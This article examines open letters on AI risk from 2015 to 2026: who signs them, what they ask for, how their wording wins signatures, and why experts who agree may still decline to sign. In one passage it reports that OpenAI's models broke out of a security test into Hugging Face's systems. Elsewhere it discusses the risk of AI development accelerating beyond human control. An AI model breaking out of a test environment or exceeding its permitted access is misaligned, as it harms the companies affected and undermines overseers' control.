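# Technical experts, open letters and public advocacy on AI risk

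## What expert letters on AI are and who signs them

An expert letter is a short public text on a disputed matter whose influence depends partly on the names and expertise of its signers. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, announced an early and widely signed letter on AI, a mild call for research into making AI systems reliable and useful. Such letters became much more frequent after March 2023 and took up more alarming subjects, including human extinction. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed one.

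Many technical researchers, meaning those who build, study or test AI systems rather than work mainly on policy or campaigning, worry about AI risk but doubt that petitions achieve much. They would rather work on how the systems behave, or on the technical tools that any rule would need, so researchers who agree about the danger may disagree about whether to sign.

### What a letter contains

A letter may contain a judgement of fact, a statement of priority and a request for action, and each needs its own support. A judgement of fact concerns what AI systems do now or will do later, such as the claim that companies are close to automating their own research. Evidence can settle it, at least eventually. A statement of priority ranks one problem against others, so it depends on values as well as evidence. A request for action specifies who should do what. Its merits depend on questions that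 facts about AI don't settle, such as whether anyone could enforce it and what it would cost.

Expert letters differ in how much policy they propose. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, usually called the CAIS Statement, is a single sentence from May 2023 that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It assumes the risk is real, gives no probability and proposes no policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), known as the Pause Letter, came out two months earlier. Its main request is that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not. Signing it also meant putting one's name to seven further proposals for governing AI, including new regulators,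 watermarking and liability for harm.

It can be hard to tell where the signed text stops. Organisers usually publish it with a preamble, a press release or a page of answers to questions, which signatories have not necessarily agreed to. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect systems already on the market, but warned that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) presents the same difficulty. A paragraph headed "Context" gives the organisers' reasons for alarm, from lost jobs to extinction. The statement itself only calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement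 that it can be done safely. A signature is good evidence that someone wants the prohibition, but weaker evidence that they believe in any particular danger.

### Whose expertise, and about what

"Expert" covers people who know quite different things. Machine-learning researchers know how to build AI systems and how quickly those systems have been improving. This knowledge is relevant to claims about what the next models will be able to do, but much less relevant to claims about how a labour market or a foreign government will react. Safety researchers study how systems fail and whether known methods can keep them under control. Their knowledge is the most relevant to letters about control, though nobody has yet had a superintelligent system to test. Executives know their companies' plans and feel the pressure from competitors, and they also stand to gain or lose from government decisions.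 Public figures mostly bring no specialist knowledge. Their signatures show that a concern has reached some constituency, which is relevant to claims about public support but to little else.

The labels that organisers use can hide these differences. The Center for AI Safety sorts its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is in the first group. Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI, is in the second, along with Bill Gates and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. This grouping makes sense if the question is whether an AI system could escape control. But the statement they all signed also compares AI with nuclear war, and Kane probably knows more about how the world manages that kind of danger than most of the computer scientists on the list.

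Economists have been the most open about the limits of what they know. In July 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and three colleagues organised a statement on AI and the economy, *We Must Act Now* (2026), released through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. One of the organisers, Tom Cunningham, compared the situation to "driving in the fog". Lichtenberg (2026), reporting on the launch, read the statement as an admission that the profession is flying blind. Economists can still say a lot about how earlier technologies changed wages and employment, but they depend on other people to judge whether AI will become radically more powerful within ten years, which is where their statement starts.

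Even a letter restricted to AI company employees can have signatories in non-technical jobs. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, is the clearest example. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the day the letter appeared and counted 1,134. Of these, 533 (nearly half) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Most of the job titles given were technical, but recruiters and sales staff also signed. Close to a quarter of the signatories (267) were anonymous, so readers know where they work but cannot judge their expertise.

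### The roles open to a scientist

The usual terms for how experts use their knowledge in politics come from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. In *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics* (2012), he imagines a visitor who wants to know where to eat. A pure scientist talks about nutrition in general. A science arbiter waits for factual questions and answers them, like a hotel concierge. An issue advocate steers the visitor to one restaurant. An honest broker lists the restaurants in town, with their prices and menus, and leaves the choice to the visitor.

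The roles carry over to AI without much trouble:

- **Pure scientist:** a researcher who works out how a language model does arithmetic and publishes the answer with no policy in mind.
- **Science arbiter:** a tester who tells a government agency, when it asks, whether a new model can find and exploit flaws in real software.
- **Issue advocate:** Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who defended the Superintelligence Statement at its launch as a plain demand for adequate safety measures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the remark.
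- **Honest broker:** an adviser who sets before a parliamentary committee the main ways of slowing AI development, including the option of doing nothing, with the likely cost of each.

The four roles reflect two disagreements, one about science and one about democracy. The first is over whether researchers should simply add to a stock of knowledge that others may draw on, or engage directly with the people who use it. The second, according to a review of Pielke's book in American Scientist, is over whether scientists are one interest group among many and may lobby like the rest, or have the job of making the choices clear to those who decide. Researchers who agree about computer science may therefore still disagree about whether signing letters is improper or a duty.

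Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* adds a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, who pushes a policy while pretending only to report the science. An AI researcher would take on this role by presenting a test result as if it alone proved that training must stop. Signing an open letter is at least honest advocacy, since everyone can see the request and who is making it.

In practice, experts do not stay in one role. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher and a vice-president at Meta, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that her evaluations, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show AI agents finding and exploiting real software vulnerabilities. She acted as a science arbiter when she measured these abilities and as an advocate when she signed the letter.

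The letter also doesn't fit neatly into Pielke's categories. Its signatories were issue advocates in that they asked for one thing, US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. But the tools are meant to give governments an option they do not have now, and Pielke expects an honest broker to widen the choice. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), borrows a better term for this from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. A "thoughtful partisan" is open about whose interests and values the work serves, and tries to help solve the common problem without closing off the public's options.

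### The main letters

The Future of Life Institute, whose co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype (Fortune, 2023), is behind four of the seven letters in the table below. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) reports that the institute announced the first of them on 11 January 2015, although the institute's website now gives the text an October date. The institute also convened the coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) describes the declaration's 33 principles. The big AI companies had no part in drafting it because the organisers did not invite them, i-SCOOP reports. By contrast, only employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder.

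Signature counts need a date because they grow, sometimes very fast. The economists' statement went from a little over 200 names to almost 2,000 in two days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The Pause Letter had more than 30,000 by its first anniversary, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). The table takes its launch figures for the CAIS Statement and *Pacing the Frontier* from DailyAI (2023) and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Software developer Simon Willison's weblog gives a later total for the employees' letter. Some of the names under the declaration come from its own site, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The latest totals for the older letters come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* and the institute's other pages.

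| Letter and launch | Organiser | Request | Who signed | Signatures and date | Source of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research Priorities letter, 11 January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | AI researchers, other academics, founders, members of the public | 11,251 (2026) | Future of Life Institute |
| Pause Letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI researchers, executives, members of the public | Over 1,100 (29 March 2023); 31,810 (2026) | Fortune; Future of Life Institute |
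| CAIS Statement, 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | No specific action; extinction risk as a global priority | AI scientists, company heads, other academics, public figures | About 350 (30 May 2023) | DailyAI |
| Superintelligence Statement, 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | AI scientists, faith leaders, former officials, media figures, members of the public | Over 50,000 (soon after launch, 2025); 134,015 (2026) | Center for AI Safety; Future of Life Institute |
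| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 4 March 2026 | Coalition convened by the Future of Life Institute | 33 principles, including liability for developers and no race to superintelligence | Unions, faith and parents' groups, campaigners, some AI researchers | Over 100 individuals (4 March 2026); over 200 entries for organisations, some repeated (May 2026) | Hardin; *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* |
| We Must Act Now, 13 July 2026 | Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham | Research on AI's economic effects; new policies and institutions | Economists, AI researchers, former officials, technology investors | Over 200 (13 July 2026); nearly 2,000 (15 July 2026) | Stanford Digital Economy Lab; Axios |
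| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped | US support for international work on tools to pace automated AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,134 (28 July 2026); 1,324 (2 August 2026) | SiliconANGLE; Willison |

These totals are a poor way to rank the letters. Anyone could sign the Superintelligence Statement, and at one stage its total of 71,390 included 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. When *AI Magazine* printed the 2015 letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with nearly 7,000 signatures, the editor found artists, filmmakers and teachers among the computer scientists. A thousand signatures from inside a handful of companies are much harder to collect, and they are evidence of opinion within those companies rather than of wider support.

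Checks on identity vary too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that the organisers confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. The Future of Life Institute checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names, but it calls people "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have announced their signature in public. Neither organisation's checks test a signatory's knowledge of AI.

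The lists also can't be added together, because the same people appear on several of them. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed the 2015 letter, the CAIS Statement and the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Some signatories changed employers between letters. Anca Dragan, for example, signed in 2023 as a Berkeley professor and in 2026 as a vice-president at Google. The table also leaves out some letters, such as the September 2025 call for international "red lines" on AI, which drew more than 200 signatories according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. Technology companies write letters too. Days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Nvidia and other large firms urged US policymakers not to ban open-source models, SiliconANGLE reported.

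The argument over these letters is mainly about why experts sign them, what they may lose by signing, and whether the letters change anything. An engineer might sign *Pacing the Frontier* because of a considered view of automated research, loyalty to colleagues, or an employer's interest in the rules its rivals will face. Experts who take sides in public may be less believed afterwards on questions of fact, and campaigning takes time away from research. A government can also read a letter with 30,000 signatures without changing its policy.

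## The case that letters state considered expert judgement

The simplest explanation of a signature is that the signatory believes the text. O'Callahan (2026), a senior software engineer at Google, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed the July 2026 letter because he agreed with it. If most signatories are like him, a letter is expert testimony, and readers can rely on it roughly as they rely on a structural engineer's opinion of a bridge when they cannot redo the calculations themselves.

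For that to work, four things have to be true:

- The signatories know the subject.
- They mean what they signed.
- What they know bears on the claims in the text.
- Officials and the public would not otherwise learn what they think.

The employees' letter is well informed, because its main factual claim concerns the automation of AI research, which some signatories watch happen every day. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining (the first stage of building a language model) at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the models do more of the work each month, including designing and analysing experiments. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, still wrote code a year earlier but now writes none, and instead gives high-level instructions to Claude, the company's model, which runs the experiments. Few people outside a handful of companies can observe this directly. Insiders know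 much less about what comes next, and Joseph admitted being unsure whether or where the acceleration would stop.

The signatories' sincerity is harder to establish. O'Callahan believes everyone he knows who signed is sincere, but he can vouch only for them, and more than a thousand people signed. Some of the public comments would be odd if written just to please an employer. Swante Scholz of Google, for example, worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. But both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so their staff did not need much courage to sign it.

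The signatories' knowledge is more relevant to the letter's warning about losing control than to its request to the US government, and some of them acknowledged this. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing means.

An anonymous Anthropic employee commented that politicians and others outside the frontier companies often still suspect that claims about AI's capabilities are marketing. Inside the companies, by this account, people argue about whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control in two years or in four. If that is right, insiders and outsiders hold very different views, and a letter is an easy way to narrow the gap. But some company leaders had already spoken in public. Stephanie Chan of Google pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported having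 the ability to slow down. The main new information in the letter was how many of the staff agreed.

Evidence can test some of these premises. Interviews, comments and signing rates bear on sincerity, as do the commercial interests that critics see behind the letters. Officials' actions after each letter bear on whether they learned anything from it.

### Common knowledge

Letters also let experts learn each other's views. In introducing its one-sentence statement of 2023, the Center for AI Safety notes that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. One stated aim of the statement is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously. The organisers of the Superintelligence Statement used the same phrase in their context paragraph. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because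 it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A group in pluralistic ignorance is far from common knowledge, because most members hold a view but each wrongly believes that the others do not.

Suppose ten researchers at one company all think the world needs a way to slow AI development, but none of them has said so. Each guesses that about two of the other nine agree, and will speak only if she expects at least four others to speak as well. All ten therefore keep quiet, and their silence seems to confirm the guess. This could continue for years even though they all agree.

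Suppose a pollster tells each of the ten researchers privately that they all agree. This does not help much, because Anna has no reason to think that Ben has also been told. She still expects Ben and the others to guess that only two agree and to say nothing, so she says nothing either. If the pollster instead reads out the result with all ten in the room, Anna knows that Ben has heard it and that Ben knows she has. Each researcher then has reason to expect others to speak up.

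Even then, they might all wait for somebody else to start. Published names help more than a poll here, because signing a letter is already speaking out. The difficulty is getting the first four names. Once those are published, each of the remaining six has the four companions she was waiting for.

Conditional signing is a way around this. Max Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, wrote that someone at a leading company would have signed the Superintelligence Statement if they hadn't feared the professional consequences. He invited company staff with similar worries to email him a promise that "I'll sign this if N others from my company do", with N set at 5, 10 or any other number. In the example above, each researcher would set N at 4. If only four write in, the organiser can't publish any names, because each researcher has only three companions. A fifth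 email meets all five conditions, and the names can appear together so that nobody has to go first.

The method fails if people require too many co-signatories. Suppose ten people write in, six who each want five others to sign with them and four who each want ten. The six can sign together, but the four cannot, because even if everyone signed, each would have only nine co-signatories. People must also trust the organiser to keep unused promises secret. And the promise protects people from signing alone, but not from an employer who resents the whole group.

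People differ in how many others must sign a letter before they will, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people agree with it. Suppose that one of ten experts will sign alone, another will sign once one other person has, another needs two others, and so on up to someone who needs nine. The first signs, then the second, and eventually all ten have signed. Now suppose that the second expert needs two others instead of one, and nothing else changes. Only the first expert signs, although the group's opinion about AI is the same as before.

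The employees' letter did attract latecomers. One of them, who wrote *We Should Slow Down* (2026), had been on holiday when the letter circulated and declared support on a personal website in August. The number of signatures also grew by 190 in the first five days. This may be a small cascade, with existing signatures encouraging new ones, but the growth would look the same if people had simply heard about the letter late.

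Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, expected more from common knowledge than Schulman did. He commented that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and the various companies all see that the others also want to slow down. Whether he is right depends on what each company would do if it knew its rivals were slowing. The table shows one company's payoff in two versions of the problem, where higher numbers are better.

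| The company's choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down (both versions) | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). Both companies will race even if each knows the other is worried, so they need an agreement that someone can verify and enforce. Klingner's hope fits the assurance game, in which a company prefers to slow down if its rival does (3 against 2). In that game, knowing that the rival has the same preference could be enough.

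The press mostly described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, rejected the comparison. He thought the danger so great that a company should stop even if nobody else did, and that each company that stopped would make it easier for the next. The letter fits the pessimistic prisoner's dilemma reading better, since its signatories ask for tools and do not assume that their agreement is enough. It also cannot show what researchers in China think, because the four companies with the most signatories are all American.

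### How wording buys signatures

A letter creates common knowledge only of the words people signed. Organisers therefore want wording that many people can accept, and the three main texts since the Pause Letter achieve this in different ways.

| | CAIS Statement (2023) | Superintelligence Statement (2025) | *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Extinction | None in the statement itself; several, including extinction, in the context paragraph | AI capabilities outrunning people's ability to understand or control the systems |
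| Likelihood | No estimate | No estimate | "a real risk" |
| Request | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Develop tools for pacing automated AI development |
| Addressee | None | None | US government |
| Timing | None | Keep the prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Build the tools now; no position on when to use them |

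The CAIS statement warned of human extinction but called for almost no specific action. "Mitigating" a risk could mean anything from more research to a ban. "A global priority" leaves room for others, and "alongside" avoids ranking AI above pandemics or nuclear war. People who wanted to build superintelligence carefully could therefore sign it, as could people who wanted nobody to build it. Tegmark observed that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the signatories.

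The Superintelligence Statement specifies an action, and it divided those two groups. Tegmark offered it to the chief executives of all the US frontier companies, and none signed. Even its concessions lost it some support. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports an exchange with the policy writer Dean Ball, who said he would have kept silent about a text that simply opposed ever building superintelligence. Ball objected to the condition of proving safety first because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who did sign, had assumed that the organisers included the condition to win over people like Ball. A signatory of the CAIS Statement, replying to Tegmark, would happily have accepted the demand for scientific consensus but rejected the one for public support because they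 distrusted direct democracy.

Supporters disagreed on whether to call the request a ban. In Hardin's launch announcement, Stuart Russell says it is not a ban "in the usual sense", while Tegmark says experts want to ban superintelligence. Headline writers followed Tegmark, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

The employees' letter is milder in three ways, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* identifies as its key moves. The first is its use of "pace" instead of "pause". Mowshowitz thinks opponents had used the Pause Letter for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. "Pace" had no such history, and it also covers gentler measures. The safety advocate Daniel Eth compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not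 bolting on a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Ball, who had joined OpenAI and signed the letter, said most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

Second, the signatories ask for an option and take no view on when to use it. This allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about how urgently a slowdown was needed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one.

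Third, the letter describes the danger vaguely. It does not mention extinction, and the phrase "emerging risks" could refer to almost anything. Even the sentence about automating AI research is indirect. The signatories report that leading companies "believe they could be close" to it, which someone could accept without sharing the belief. They assert as their own view a "real risk" that development accelerates out of control.

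The milder wording seems to have helped. Amodei had signed the CAIS Statement, was presumably among the chief executives who turned down the Superintelligence Statement, and signed again in 2026. Ball and, apparently, Boaz Barak of OpenAI had criticised the 2025 text as unworkable before signing the new one. But shortly before the employees' letter, OpenAI's models had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people may have signed because of that incident and would have accepted blunter language.

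### Does the 2026 letter play down the danger?

Nate Soares thought the signatories should have been much blunter. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. He went through the letter clause by clause, and Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, answered each of his points.

Soares objected first to the opening, in which the signatories call a dramatically better future possible but "not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the weakest sentence and regretted it. Soares also disliked the phrase "To realize AI's potential",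 because AI also has the potential to kill everyone. Mowshowitz found this criticism too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside".

The most serious charge concerns the phrase "emerging risks". Soares suspected that the public would take it to mean incidents like the one at Hugging Face, while the signatories meant AI systems that improve themselves and eventually displace humanity. Each side could then believe that the other shared its meaning. Mowshowitz conceded that the phrase was deliberately as ambiguous as possible, but defended it. Soares also saw little use in "security measures" and "oversight" against a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Mowshowitz replied that they help at the margin, and that getting people to accept a necessary step is a reasonable way to begin.

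Soares proposed saying instead that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz preferred this wording but supported the published version, because he believed the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. He defended the letter more generally as being on the "Pareto frontier" between how much a text can express and who will sign it, meaning that any stronger version would have lost signatures. Soares did not think this excused much. He was glad of the statement, especially its clarity about automated research, but he called it "a far cry from real candor".

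Nobody circulated Soares's version, so Mowshowitz's claim is a guess about what people would have done. He is probably right about "stop", given how company leaders responded to a proposed prohibition in 2025. His claim about the description of the danger is weaker. Amodei, Schulman, Anca Dragan, Dawn Song and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba all signed a 2023 statement containing the word "extinction", and it is hard to see why they would have refused to sign another. The word might have put off less prominent signatories. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely, and an anonymous colleague thought people had exaggerated the models' security capabilities.

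Drake Thomas of Anthropic partly supports both men. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Thomas endorsed the letter as written and thought it probably close to the best possible for that level of consensus. But Thomas also gave a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, and a further 30% chance of a future that falls radically short of what a wiser civilisation could have achieved. Thomas stressed that these figures were very approximate. Even so, readers could not infer from "not guaranteed" that a signatory held such a view.

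### Is a text written to be signable still a judgement?

The letter can be read as considered expert judgement if it is taken as the minimum its signatories agree on. When people with different opinions sign the same sentence, it tends to express what the least worried of them will accept, so readers cannot take the letter's mild tone as a measure of how worried its signatories are. Sawyer and Carroll disagree about how attractive a slowdown is, but both think that somebody should work out in advance how to do one. This is a real judgement, and a contested one, since O'Callahan had to defend it against people who wanted to accelerate and "win the AI race". The Decoder therefore went too far when it concluded from the signatories' comments that signing did not mean agreement.

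This reading fails if the signatories mean different things by the same words and share no common claim. "Pace" does express a common claim, because everyone who signed wants governments or companies to be able to deliberately control the speed of development. "Emerging risks" is less informative, since it shows that the signatories see some risks but very little about which ones.

A text can also attract signatures by leaving out how anyone would carry out the request. Tegmark defended this omission in the Superintelligence Statement. He argued that societies decided to ban child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour", and that lawyers can work out the details once there is the political will. The writer Scott Alexander similarly thought that a vague statement of intent can establish that people care, and that they can then come up with specific plans. Ball answered that restrictions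 on child labour are far easier to implement. He thought that only a global body with dangerous powers could enforce a ban on superintelligence, and that a text that spelled this out "would not feel nice to sign".

Someone can sensibly judge that nobody should build superintelligence yet without knowing how to prevent it, just as a doctor can identify a disease without having a cure. But Ball has a point that such a signature is evidence only for that judgement. It does not show that the signatory would accept the enforcement needed, or has even thought about it. The employees' letter is less open to this objection because its signatories admit that the tools do not exist and ask for help developing them.

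Politicians may not respect these limits. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand an immediate pause, and cited their own scientists as having called for "a pause button". The signatories of the July letter had avoided the word "pause" and had not asked anyone to stop. Some of them held stronger views than the letter expressed. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes one signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. By September Pachocki believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The July letter does not show whether Pachocki already thought so when signing it.

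## Why researchers who agree with a letter may still not sign it

Careful people are reluctant to sign letters that might be used as Senator Sanders used the July 2026 letter. A researcher can accept every sentence of a text and still expect others to read more into it. The fullest record of this and other reasons comes from 2025, when the organisers of a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence privately sought signatures from people who had done technical work on AI safety, mostly outside the frontier companies. Some people agreed with the statement but declined to sign, and the organisers published the reasons they had heard, along with their replies. Because the organisers wanted signatures and did not say how many people gave each reason, their list is better evidence of what the objections are than of how common they are.

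### Objections from people who agreed

Many of the complaints were about wording. People disliked an ambiguous term, wanted a more exact sentence, or would have signed if the text had also mentioned their main concern. Researchers have reason to be this careful, because they are worth listening to partly for trying to say only what they believe, and once they sign a loose sentence, other people decide what it means. Mowshowitz reports that when the Superintelligence Statement came out, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called it a "Stop AI" letter, although it concerned only superintelligence.

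The organisers answered that any short sentence will leave out a nuance somebody wants, and that changing one word means going back to everyone who has already agreed. Signatories, they said, could publish their caveats elsewhere. They argued that "the sky is blue" is not strictly true either, but is true enough if powerful people are insisting that the sky is green. But they accepted that nobody should sign a sentence that misstates their view, even if they strongly agree with its core.

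That seems right for small nuances. It works less well for the wording of the demand itself, because caveats usually reach fewer people than the signature does. For example, a policymaker had told one of the organisers that the CAIS Statement did not make clear whether experts wanted international cooperation, and the organiser admitted that one could read it as a request for more research funding.

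One commenter thought that before writing a statement, the organisers should have asked the researchers whose signatures they most wanted what sort of statement they would sign. The organisers could then have drafted a text that was certain to have some support, and expected to revise it several times. Another commenter said that scientific bodies write position statements in much this way. The Superintelligence Statement may have started similarly, since someone who was circulating it privately believed that some major signatories had signed on before they received it.

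Consulting researchers before finalizing a letter would resolve most complaints about wording. But it gives the most cautious people a say over the content, and it helps less if the aim is to get researchers to repeat in public something specific they already say in private.

Other people said that taking a position on policy needs more deliberation than giving an opinion on facts. This is probably the best objection. A safety researcher may know that no existing method would reliably control a superintelligence, but know no more than any other well-read person about how a ban would work or what its downsides would be. Some doubted that governments would ever give up something so valuable. The organisers replied that governments have so far given up human cloning, and that people can state their view without predicting that it will prevail.

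On the main point, the organisers replied that policymakers say they need clear signals from experts to justify difficult decisions, and that silence is not neutral. Someone who occasionally speaks to policymakers commented similarly under Mowshowitz's post on the employees' letter, saying that officials know they don't know what is important, so a credible public signal gives them cover to act. This is a good reason to think the signal would be useful, but it doesn't make the researcher competent to give it. The organisers partly conceded this, writing that experts are not qualified to time a pause and that expert authority covers only a small part of what a statement could contain. A researcher who takes this seriously might sign a sentence about the danger but support the ban only as a citizen, without giving her job title.

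The statement also contained no way to lift the ban. People who think AI could eventually do enormous good have reason to fear a ban that stays in place after it is no longer justified, and the organisers mentioned nuclear power and drug regulation as cases that people worry about. They answered that no ban is permanent. They wanted this one to be at least as hard to overturn as the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and they expected scientific consensus and public support to end it when the time came. They accepted that this adds some risk of delay.

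People may still object to a letter that states when its proposed restrictions would end. The Superintelligence Statement contains almost exactly these two conditions, and each put off at least one person.

Several people thought the safety community had limited political capital, meaning the goodwill and attention a group can use to get decision-makers to act. The argument for saving it draws on a view associated with the economist Milton Friedman, that large policy changes usually come when advocates are ready to exploit a crisis. If a serious AI accident is likely to come before any ban, a failed demand now wastes attention and gives opponents something to quote later.

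The organisers replied that a crisis helps only people who have prepared for it, and that making expert opinion widely known is part of the preparation. One of them still found the CAIS Statement useful in conversation two years after its launch. They also described the situation as a stag hunt (or assurance game), because each person who waits for a better moment makes those who speak now more likely to fail.

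They were less convincing when they doubted that signing would use up any political capital. Mowshowitz declined to sign the Pause Letter, which he considered deeply flawed, but was glad at the time that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, partly because it weakened the CAIS Statement that followed. If he is right, a poor letter can harm people who never signed it. The difference between the two texts may matter, because a statement of priority can stay in use for years, while a demand for a six-month halt soon goes out of date.

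Finally, some people did not want to put themselves forward. The organisers called this a fair preference and suggested conditional signing, which Tegmark had offered to company staff. That does little for someone who advises officials privately and wants to seem neutral. The organisers suggested that people who had already spoken in public consider whether they would ask to be taken off a list of everyone on record as favouring a ban. Anyone who would not ask has little reason left to refuse to sign, apart from the letter's wording.

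### Callard's case against petitions

Better drafting could answer many of these objections, but not that of Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago who does not sign petitions at all. In 2019 she declined to sign one that opposed deplatforming philosophers for their views on sex and gender, and explained why in the New York Times. The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes her argument at length and rejects it in *Philosopher: Do not sign petitions* (2019), on the blog Why Evolution Is True.

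Callard describes a petition as a statement of a position, perhaps with an argument, followed by a list of endorsers meant to persuade by their number and respectability. She allows that believing something because many people believe it is not always wrong, but calls it "always intellectually uninquisitive", because their agreement doesn't explain why the belief is true. She says a single expert can answer questions, but a crowd of them is "about as conducive to conversation as a firing squad". She adds that philosophers would never use a petition to settle whether possible worlds are real, and that they should not change their methods just because a question has become urgent.

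The Faculty Lounge's *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?* quotes Callard as saying that a petition without its signatures still contains an argument, which people can then answer with a counterargument instead of a counterpetition. It also quotes her comparison of philosophers who persuade by majority or authority to doctors who use an unsound procedure.

The law professor who wrote the Faculty Lounge piece found the medical comparison odd, since medicine depends heavily on consensus about which treatments are safe and effective. Coyne made the related point that a call to cut emissions carries more weight from a hundred recognised climatologists than from one, who is easy to dismiss as a crank. Each of the hundred has looked at the question slightly differently, so their agreement gives an outsider some evidence, and this is the argument for treating a letter as expert testimony.

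How much extra signatures add to the evidence for a letter's claim depends on whether the experts reached their views independently. Suppose each expert is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, and a reader starts with no opinion. One expert's answer gives odds of 3 to 2 that it is correct. If ten experts reach the same answer independently, the odds are 3/2 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 58 to 1. If nine of the ten are trusting the tenth, the odds are still 3 to 2. For signatories who work at the same few companies, read the same papers and socialize with each other, the odds are somewhere in between.

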